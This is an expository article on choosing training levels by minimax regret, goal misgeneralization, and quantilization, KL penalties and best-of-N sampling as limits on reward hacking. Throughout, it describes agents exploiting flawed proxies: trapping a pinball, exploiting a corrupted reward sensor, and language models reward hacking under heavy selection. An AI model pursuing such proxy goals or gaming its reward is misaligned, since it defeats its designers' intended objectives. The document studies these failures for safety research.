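
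## Training environments chosen by regret

When an agent learns its policy by practising in a simulator, someone has to choose the worlds it practises on. Each world is called a *level*, such as a maze with a particular arrangement of walls. In *unsupervised environment design*, a second program, the level designer, picks the levels while the agent learns. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed this approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* because listing every important case by hand is slow and error-prone.

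### How the choice of levels sets the rule

The agent adjusts its policy to raise its average return on the levels it receives, so the decision rule it ends up following depends on how the level designer picks those levels.

| Level designer | Levels it picks | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | All levels with equal probability | Laplace |
| Hostile designer | Those where the agent's return is lowest | Maximin |
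| PAIRED | Those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return | Minimax regret |

If the designer picks every level with equal probability, the agent's average return in training is its Laplace score. If the designer instead picks levels to minimize the agent's return, the agent can improve only by doing better on its worst levels. If training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the agent has a maximin policy. By the same argument, the agent has a minimax regret policy at such a point if the designer picks levels to maximize regret.

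Dennis and colleagues draw these parallels themselves, using Milnor's paper. They also prove that a level designer can implement almost any decision rule under ignorance by choosing levels based on the current policy. The rule only has to rank policy A above policy B whenever A's worst return is higher than B's best, and rank two policies equally if both earn the same fixed return on every level.

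In a maze, randomly placed walls rarely form long corridors, so domain randomization gives the agent little practice with them. A level designer that minimizes the agent's return can wall off the goal. Every policy then has a worst return of 0, so maximin ranks all policies equally and the agent learns nothing. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the levels and the policies, avoids this by limiting the level designer to building blocks that keep every level solvable. This restriction requires someone to know in advance what makes a level solvable.

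### PAIRED's three players

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) avoids unsolvable levels without such knowledge. It trains three neural networks together: the *protagonist*, which is the agent the designers want to use, an *antagonist* that learns the same task, and an *adversary* that builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
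2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents earn 0 and the estimated regret is 0, so the adversary gains nothing. It gains most from the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, because the antagonist earns more for a shorter route. In the mazes, reaching the goal earned 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist earns about 0.96 for a 10-step route and 0.64 for a 100-step route. Once the protagonist can solve the short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

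The protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist can't gain even by changing their strategies together. If neither can gain alone but they could gain together, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

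The experiments favour PAIRED, though its agents were unreliable. On a hand-made labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a hostile designer and 0% for those trained with domain randomization. On another unseen maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

### Success whenever success is possible

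Dennis and colleagues argue for minimax regret with a theorem. It assumes that every return is clearly a success or a failure, that returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure, and that one policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these assumptions, any minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels.

The proof is short. Suppose successes earn between 75 and 100 points and failures between −1 and 0, so the gap is 75.

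1. Take the policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. On a solvable level, both it and the best policy earn between 75 and 100, so its regret is at most 25. On an unsolvable level, its regret is at most 1.
2. The minimax-regret policy must therefore have a largest regret of 25 or less.
3. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there, so minimax regret cannot select it.

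Maximin and Laplace lack this property, as two examples with the same payoff ranges show. Bold marks the choice under each rule.

| Example | Policy | Returns | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | A | 0 on both | 0 | **0** | 100 |
| Two levels | B | 100 and −1 | **49.5** | −1 | **1** |
| Five levels | A | 75 on all | 75 | **75** | **25** |
| Five levels | B to F | 0 on one level (a different one for each policy), 100 on the rest | **80** | 0 | 100 |

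In the two-level example, maximin gives up a sure success on the solvable level to avoid losing 1 point on the other. In the five-level example, Laplace picks a policy that fails on a solvable level, although A never fails. Maximizing expected return with other level probabilities would not select A either, because the expected returns of B to F average 80 under any probabilities, so at least one of them beats A.

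Laplace's poor choice in this example depends on the return for failing a level. If failing earned −30 instead of 0, policies B to F would average 74 and Laplace would choose A. The example also assumes that the agent commits to one policy. An agent that picks one of B to F at random has an expected return of 80 on every level and a largest regret of 20. Minimax regret ranks this mix above A, even though the mix fails in a fifth of all runs. The theorem does not cover this case, because mixing can produce expected returns that are neither successes nor failures. For instance, an even mix of B and C has an expected return of 50 on each of the two levels where one of them fails. Neural-network policies usually randomize, so the theorem gives less protection than it seems to.

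### When some regret cannot be removed

The third assumption fails if two levels look the same to the agent but need different behaviour. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses a T-shaped maze in which the goal is hidden at the left or right end. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is choose each end half the time, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 on both versions. The simulator also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9.

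| Policy | Goal on the left | Goal on the right | Ordinary maze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly, solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guesses evenly, fails ordinary mazes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that solves ordinary mazes is never worse than one that doesn't, and is sometimes better, but minimax regret ranks the two equally. This violates the strict dominance axiom. The agent also stops learning, because a designer that picks the mazes with the highest regret shows it only T-mazes, where it cannot improve, even though it could still improve on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

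In the lift-cable example, minimax regret avoided a tie between the careful and reckless policies because an unavoidable loss causes no regret. Unavoidable ignorance does cause regret, which can bring the tie back. Suppose the robot must also guess which of two identical boxes is safe to open, and a wrong guess loses 200 points. Choosing each box with equal probability gives an expected regret of 100 whichever box is safe, and no policy can guarantee less. The reckless policy's regret of 94 with a sound cable is below 100, so it no longer affects the largest regret, and minimax regret ranks the two policies equally.

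### Refining the rule

Beukman and colleagues break such ties by applying minimax regret repeatedly:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the adversary shows at equilibrium.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it follows this policy on those levels.
3. Apply minimax regret to the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
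4. Repeat until the process has covered every level.

In the example, the agent first learns to guess evenly in T-mazes. It then trains on ordinary mazes, which look different, and learns to solve them. The largest regret over all levels never rises, and each round lowers the largest regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

The refinement does not fully satisfy strict dominance. If a level looks exactly like one from an earlier round, the agent's behaviour there is already fixed, even if another minimax-regret policy would do better. Applying minimax regret again after each observation would not solve this safely. In a betting example from Beukman and colleagues, a clue is right 99% of the time. A policy that follows the clue has a maximum regret of $2, but one that recalculates after seeing the clue ignores it and has a maximum regret of $100.

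They tested ReMiDi, an algorithm that approximates the refined rule, against *robust prioritized level replay*, a common regret-based method. This method estimates regret on random levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent only on stored levels. In one test, the agent had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and on others it had to guess for ten times the reward or penalty. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, while a wrong choice on a visible level has a regret of only 2. The replay method trained almost entirely on the guessing levels, and its agent chose more or less randomly even when it could see the answer. The ReMiDi agent always chose the correct lever when it was visible.

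The results for simulated walking robots were similar. In some levels the robot had to take an arbitrary action that it could not know, and in the others it had to walk. On the walking task, a four-legged robot scored −50 after replay training and 257 after ReMiDi, and a two-legged robot scored 126 and 344.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and report that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that existing methods estimate regret so poorly that they pick other levels by accident, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

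### Learning the wrong goal

Regret-based training may improve safety most when an agent can do well in training while pursuing an unintended goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, and in nearly every training level the cheese is in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere after deployment, the mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner but ignores the cheese. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The reward function is correct, but the agent has learned a *proxy goal* that usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal.

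Domain randomization is vulnerable here because the Laplace rule violates split invariance. Suppose a small network can learn either to run to the corner, which earns 1 if the cheese is there and 0 otherwise, or to search, which takes longer and earns 0.9 wherever the cheese is. With one level where the cheese is in the corner and one where it is elsewhere, searching has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.5. But suppose the level generator makes 19 versions of the corner level that differ only in wall colour. Running to the corner then averages 0.95 over the 20 levels, so the Laplace rule chooses it. If the agent must commit to one of these policies, minimax regret chooses searching in both cases, because its largest regret is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for running to the corner.

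The copies would make no difference to an agent that could learn the best behaviour for every level, because that policy has the highest average return however the levels are weighted. Real training only gets close to the highest average. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Returns in their analysis lie between 0 and 1. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount.

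Their theorem about average return shows that an agent can finish training with the wrong goal if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose these levels make up 1% of the training levels, and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best average return. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal can meet this criterion because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and so at most 0.01 on average. If all levels after deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each, its average loss is more than 0.8. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

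Their theorem about minimax regret rules this outcome out. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. An agent within 0.02 of that minimum falls short of optimal by at most 0.02 on any level, and so on any mixture of levels it meets later. The comparison is tilted toward minimax regret, because getting within 0.02 on every level is much harder than getting within 0.02 on average.

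The guarantee also requires the reward function to be correct on the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. A designer that selects levels for high regret could then concentrate training on the levels where the reward function is wrong.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels between 0.001% and 10%, and tested them only on distinguishing levels.

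| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys, even unneeded ones | About 10% |

With smaller shares, domain randomization produced agents that pursued the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method tested still produced cheese-seeking agents at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The methods tested were robust level replay and ACCEL, which also edits the stored levels, for example by moving an object (*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, 2025).

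When given the exact regret, ACCEL remained robust in all three environments at every positive share, down to 0.001%. The researchers calculated the regret using an algorithm that solves each maze, which designers will rarely have for a realistic task. Without the exact regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. It estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had earned so far, and agents rarely earn a high return by chance when there are few chests. ACCEL therefore underestimated the regret of distinguishing levels and did not favour them.

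The share of distinguishing levels still matters for these methods because a designer can store a level only after finding it. At a share of 0.001%, only one random level in 100,000 is distinguishing. So in practice, regret-based training also depends on how the level generator divides up the possibilities, even though the minimax-regret rule does not. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some.

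Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin, in which a hostile designer chooses levels to minimize the agent's return, can also allow goal misgeneralization. If some levels offer only low returns to any policy, the designer can concentrate on those instead of the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

A later experiment helps explain why the wrong goal comes first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, which is small enough for regret to be calculated exactly. The cheese was placed at random in 60% of levels and in the corner in the rest. In a typical training run, the agent at first moved up or left with equal probability. It then began heading for the corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way, and later learned to go straight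 to the cheese. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have been competent at reaching the corner but would have missed cheese that wasn't on the way.

Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory in which learning trades regret against complexity. A simpler policy with higher regret wins until the number of training runs *n* satisfies

*n* / log *n* = (extra complexity of the better policy) / (average regret it saves).

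Making distinguishing levels half as common halves the regret saved, so by this formula the agent needs roughly twice as much training to switch. The proof applies to an idealized form of Bayesian learning, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still unknown. The paper does not test levels chosen by regret, but by the same formula, showing distinguishing levels more often should make the agent switch earlier.

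### Errors in estimated regret

The failure in Keys and Chests is one case of a general problem, because calculating exact regret requires the best possible return on every level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that finds this return by training a separate policy on each level, which takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to use the highest return the agent has earned on the level instead. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1, its estimated regret when it earns 1 is 0, while its true regret is 2.

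Luck can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a level gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The true regret is 0, but the highest return so far will soon be 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. PAIRED's estimate has a similar bias because it subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. With four antagonist runs on this level, the estimate averages about 0.44. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can lead the designer to concentrate on tasks where the agent does badly by chance and to miss useful ones.

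Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also find that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Their new estimate gave better results, and combining it with a new way of generating levels helped most in large environments.

Other researchers choose levels without estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) scores a level by its *learnability*, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. Levels that the agent always or never solves score 0, and those it solves half the time get the highest score, 0.25. This avoids mastered and impossible levels, but it does not prevent stagnation in the T-maze, where an agent that guesses evenly succeeds half the time and can never improve. The minimax regret guarantees also no longer apply.

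An adversary trained on an estimate of regret can exploit flaws in the estimate, just as a chatbot can exploit a flawed reward model. *PROWL* (2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts how a simulated world will respond to actions, on situations that an adversary finds. The adversary earns reward for the world model's prediction errors, which stand in for regret. In most runs, these errors rose as the adversary found hard cases and fell as the world model learned from them. In one setting, the adversary moved the camera wildly, which kept the errors high without giving the world model anything useful to learn.

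## Quantilization: maximin over hidden costs

An agent that searches hard for a high score tends to find the errors in whatever produces the score, whether that is a reward model or an estimate of regret. Quantilization limits how hard the agent searches. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a 2016 workshop paper.

The designer supplies a proxy reward and a trusted *base distribution* over actions, such as those people take in the same job. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would accept a market crash if that made more money, but a quantilizer based on human traders would be unlikely to do anything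 they almost never do.

Let B(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and U(*a*) its proxy reward. The quantilizer starts with the action that has the highest proxy reward and works down, giving each action a probability of B(*a*)/*q* until the total reaches 1. If an action would push the total past 1, it gets only the remaining probability, and the actions below it get none. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it takes the action with the highest proxy reward among those with nonzero base probability. In a task with many steps, each "action" can be a whole policy.

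This definition doesn't look like any of the four rules, since it doesn't refer to worlds. Some versions, including one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), use a uniform base distribution. This differs from Laplace's rule because it gives equal probabilities to options rather than to worlds.

### A limit on hidden costs

The rule becomes visible once we say what might be wrong with the proxy. Suppose the true value of an action is U(*a*) − *c*(*a*), where *c*(*a*) is a hidden cost that is never negative. The designer doesn't know *c*, but believes that the base distribution is fairly harmless, so that the average of *c* under B is at most *k*. Every cost function within that limit is a possible world. The maximin policy π then achieves

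max over π of min over *c* of the sum of π(*a*) × (U(*a*) − *c*(*a*)) over all actions.

Taylor's result is that a quantilizer solves this problem. The argument has four steps.

1. Let *t* be the largest value of π(*a*)/B(*a*), the factor by which the policy raises an action's probability above its base level. Since π(*a*) is never more than *t* × B(*a*), the policy's expected hidden cost is at most *t* times the base distribution's, or *tk*.
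2. Some world reaches this bound. Put the entire cost on the action with the largest ratio, with *c*(*a*) = *k*/B(*a*). Its average under B is exactly *k*, and the policy's expected cost is *tk*. (If the policy takes an action that has no base probability, its hidden cost has no limit.)
3. The policy's worst case is therefore its expected proxy reward minus *tk*. For a given *t*, the best policy gives the top actions as much probability as the cap *t* × B(*a*) allows. That is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*.
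4. It remains to choose *q* so as to maximize the guarantee:

expected proxy reward − *k*/*q*.

The cap follows from the definition. A quantilizer assigns probability B(*a*)/*q* to each action above the cutoff, at most that to the action at the cutoff, and zero to the rest. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. These factors can still be too large. If one human action in 1,000 is a disaster with a very high proxy reward, a 0.01-quantilizer causes the disaster 10% of the time.

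### Ten actions

Suppose ten actions are equally likely under the base distribution and have proxy rewards of 1 to 10, and let *k* = 0.8.

| *q* | Actions drawn from | Average proxy reward | Worst hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9–10 | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 8–10 | 9 | 2.67 | 6.33 |
| 0.4 | 7–10 | 8.5 | 2 | **6.5** |
| 0.5 | 6–10 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
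| 1 (imitation) | 1–10 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |

The best *q* is 0.4. A shortcut for finding it is to go down the list, adding actions as long as the next one's proxy reward is higher than the guarantee so far. The action worth 7 is added because the top three guarantee only 6.33, but the action worth 6 is not, because the top four already guarantee 6.5.

In this example, *q* = 0.4 is the maximin choice only if *k* is between 0.6 and 1. A designer who picks *q* by hand may therefore miss the maximin choice for the costs they actually face. With *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.8, the agent's guarantee is 2, which is worse than that of plain imitation. The opposite mistake is to keep *q* at 0.4 when there are no hidden costs. The agent then passes over the best action three times out of four without any benefit, which violates strong domination.

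A designer who knows *k* can instead decide how much expected hidden cost is tolerable and divide *k* by that amount to get *q*. But *k* is hard to measure. People can inspect a few hundred ordinary actions for harm, but a sample that small will usually miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 actions.

### Why a cautious agent would draw lots

With hidden costs, an action with a proxy value of 10 does not dominate one with a proxy value of 7, because in some worlds the entire cost falls on the first action. Choosing the second therefore looks irrational only when the proxy is assumed to be right. The hidden cost could be as high as 8, but an agent that draws uniformly from the top four actions incurs it only a quarter of the time, so its expected loss is at most 2. This limit holds only because the costs are fixed before the draw.

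The other rules treat the same hidden costs differently. If there are ten worlds, each with a hidden cost of 8 on a different action, Laplace gives every action an average hidden cost of 0.8, so it chooses the action worth 10 and never randomizes. Minimax regret randomizes over the same four actions as maximin, but it gives the top one a probability of 34% and each of the others 22%. Its guarantee is 5.9, compared with 6.5 for maximin.

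Under the Hurwicz rule, if the set of worlds also includes one with no hidden cost, that world is every policy's best case, so a policy's score is its expected proxy reward minus (1 − β)*k*/*q*. A Hurwicz agent is therefore also a quantilizer, but it acts as though *k* were smaller. At β = 0.5, its best *q* is 0.3. So nobody can tell from *q* alone whether a designer is a pessimist with a low estimate of *k* or a partial optimist with a higher one.

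The guarantee holds only on average over draws. The agent takes one action, and if that action is the bad one, it incurs the full 8 points.

### When imitating or maximizing is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden rewards that can be positive or negative. The base distribution's average hidden reward is still at least −*k*, but large hidden benefits may now offset large hidden harms in that average. The table applies Carey's theorems to the ten actions.

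| Possible hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.4 | 6.5 |
| At most 1 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.6 | 5.5 |
| At least −3, no upper limit | Maximization | 7 |
| At least −8, no upper limit | Imitation | 4.7 |
| No limits | Imitation | 4.7 |

In the second row, the guarantee of a *q*-quantilizer falls by a further (1 − *q*)/*q* times the largest possible benefit. When harm is bounded but benefits are not, no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximization and imitation. A quantilizer combines the drawbacks of both, because the hidden benefits may all belong to actions it has dropped. If neither harm nor benefits are bounded, any departure from the base distribution can be arbitrarily bad.

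This could happen with the warehouse robot. Suppose human operators spend one trip in ten checking the gate at the top of the stairs. The proxy counts parcels, so it ranks those trips last, and a 0.4-quantilizer never makes them. But the operators' trips were harmless on average partly because of those checks. Assuming that hidden rewards are never positive means assuming that people do nothing useful that the proxy misses, which I doubt is true of many workplaces.

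Carey also warns that methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations usually settle on a single action. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any single action has a base probability of zero, so its hidden cost has no upper bound.

### Three experiments from 2019

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit.

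| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | −1 per time step | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

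For each *q* (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01), Carey trained a network to imitate the top fraction *q* of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents every time.

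The evidence that quantilizers outperform imitation is much weaker, since they clearly beat it only in Hopper. Pinball, where they did not clearly beat it, was the only task where the theory provides a guarantee, because the hidden reward there is never positive. A lack of data may partly explain these results. At *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer learns from about 38 Hopper demonstrations but only 9 car runs and 4 pinball games.

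### Choosing among states instead of actions

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, then goes there and stays.

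Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a fraction *f* of the states is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach the threshold. In the worst case, every corrupt state reaches it too and is really worth 0. The agent picks one of those with a probability of at most *f*/(1 − δ), so its expected true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − *f*/(1 − δ)).

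The guaranteed reward is highest at δ = 1 − √*f*, where it equals (1 − √*f*)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, it is about 0.94. Everitt and colleagues state the result as a worst-case regret of at most 0.06, which is 1 minus the guaranteed reward. The threshold that minimizes their bound therefore maximizes the guaranteed reward, so it is a maximin choice.

They also show that the outcome depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time.

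In their experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard method) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
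| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents did far better than the others, but their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45. An agent that lands on the corrupt tile stays there permanently. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, which was the worst of the three thresholds when there was one goal tile. Choosing between the goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability would have averaged about 0.45. High rewards are rare on this grid, so the guarantee does not apply.

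### Adding actions that nobody wants

Quantilizers violate menu independence. With *q* = 0.5 and two actions worth 10 and 5 that are equally likely under the base distribution, the agent always takes the first, which fills the top half of that distribution. If a third action worth 1 is added, so that each has a base probability of 1/3, the agent can take any one action with probability at most 2/3. It then takes the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, even though the new action is worse than both.

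Choosing *q* again after the third action is added does not prevent this. With *k* = 2 and only the first two actions available, maximin takes the 10 for certain, which guarantees 6. Adding the third action lowers that guarantee to 4, so maximin now prefers an even mix of the 10 and the 5, which guarantees 4.5.

This is consistent with maximin's menu independence, because the new action changes the set of worlds. It lowers the first action's base probability from 1/2 to 1/3, which raises the largest hidden cost that action could have from 2*k* to 3*k*. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour limits the effect. If people would use the new action 2% of the time, a 0.5-quantilizer takes the 10 with probability 98%.

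A uniform distribution over a list of commands has no such protection. Suppose an agent has 100 commands, and one of them exploits a bug to get the highest proxy reward. A 0.1-quantilizer uses that command 10% of the time. If a software update adds nine aliases for it, the agent exploits the bug 92% of the time. Laplace is sensitive to copied worlds in the same way, and this is the real resemblance between the two rules. The formal guarantee still holds after the update, but only because the aliases make *k* about nine times as large.

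### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Chatbot developers rarely cap probabilities and usually rely on the KL penalty instead, with a reference model serving as the base distribution. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that a policy trained with such a penalty is also optimal for a reward function chosen by an adversary whose budget depends on the penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the reward changes the adversary can make under KL and related penalties. At the optimum, the adversary lowers each action's reward by its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. All actions are then equally good, so the agent gains nothing by changing how often it takes each one.

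These penalties and the quantilizer's cap are therefore all forms of maximin. They differ in the hidden costs they allow.

| Limit on hidden costs under the base distribution | Worst expected cost for policy π | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Average of *c* at most *k* | *k* × the largest π(*a*)/B(*a*) | Quantilizer |
| Average of *c*² at most ε² | ε × √(average of π(*a*)/B(*a*) under π) | Chi-squared penalty |
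| Average of exp(*c*/α) at most 1 | α × KL divergence | KL penalty |

The last row limits the hidden cost of rare actions most tightly. With α = 1, an action with a base probability of one in a million can have a hidden cost of at most log(1,000,000), or about 14. Under the first row with *k* = 0.1, the limit for the same action is 100,000.

If costs that large are possible, a KL penalty gives little protection. A policy that takes the one-in-a-million action 10% of the time has a KL divergence of about 1.06, roughly the same as best-of-7 sampling, but its expected hidden cost could be 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the action at most once in 100,000 times, so the expected cost is at most 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier demonstration that KL-penalized training can still lead to reward hacking when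 the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows.

### Best-of-*N* sampling as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-*N* sampling also favours high scores without leaving the base distribution. Khalaf and colleagues explain that it multiplies an answer's probability by *N* × *u*^(*N*−1), where *u* is the answer's proxy-reward percentile, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. This factor is at most *N*, so the worst hidden cost is *Nk*, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*. For the same worst case, the quantilizer gets a higher proxy reward. With *N* = 10, the average percentile is 95 for the quantilizer and 91 for best-of-10.

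The next table returns to the ten actions with *k* = 0.8. The penalties have roughly the strength that gives them their best guarantee.

| Method | Chance of the top action | Average proxy reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.4 | 25% | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 29% | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| KL penalty, α = 3 | 29% | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Best of 3 | 27% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Best of 10 | 65% | 9.5 | 4.3 |
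| Best of 100 | almost 100% | 10 | 2.0 |

The quantilizer necessarily performs best in this table, which uses the set of hidden costs for which it is optimal. The best-of-*N* rows are more informative. Their guarantee rises from 4.7 for one draw to 5.8 for three, then falls as more draws make choosing the top action almost certain.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality follows a similar pattern under general conditions, either moving in one direction as *N* grows or turning once. They tested small reward models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using a stronger reward model as the judge. Where quality rose and then fell, choosing the right *N* kept it at its peak. Where the small model was misleading throughout, it was best not to select at all. Finding the right *N* requires true scores for a sample of answers, much as choosing *q* requires knowing *k*.

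Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a sampling method that does not get worse with more candidates. Like a quantilizer, it never picks an answer that scores below a cutoff, but above the cutoff an answer's probability grows with its score. This is the chi-squared penalty in the tables. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*N* rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method will, in some case, fall short of a good comparison policy by at least a quarter of ε√C. Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers, and C is the average of π(*a*)/B(*a*) for the comparison policy.

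Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that in practice a well-tuned best-of-*N* mostly did better than this method, either in quality or by using less computation. They judge answers by *win-rate*, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-*N* with a suitable *N* is optimal on that measure. It still leads to reward hacking when *N* is too large. Their remedy penalizes any probability a policy gives an answer above M times the base probability. A policy with no such excess obeys a quantilizer's cap with *q* = 1/M, so this remedy is the closest to Taylor's proposal.

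However, win-rate is a poor measure of safety because an answer that is slightly worse than the alternative and one that causes a disaster each count as a single loss. The optimality of best-of-*N* is therefore weak evidence that it controls the rare, very large costs that a quantilizer's cap is meant to limit.

Adding random noise to each score before choosing the highest can also limit how much selection exploits the reward model's errors. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) does this mainly to protect the privacy of the people whose judgments trained the reward model. As *N* grows, the result approaches the policy that a KL penalty would produce, with the noise scale acting as α. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise scale is 2, the average overestimate levels off at 0.5. In tests with two language models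 and four reward models, increasing *N* did not reduce accuracy as it did for best-of-*N*. The proof for normally distributed errors does not cover heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often.

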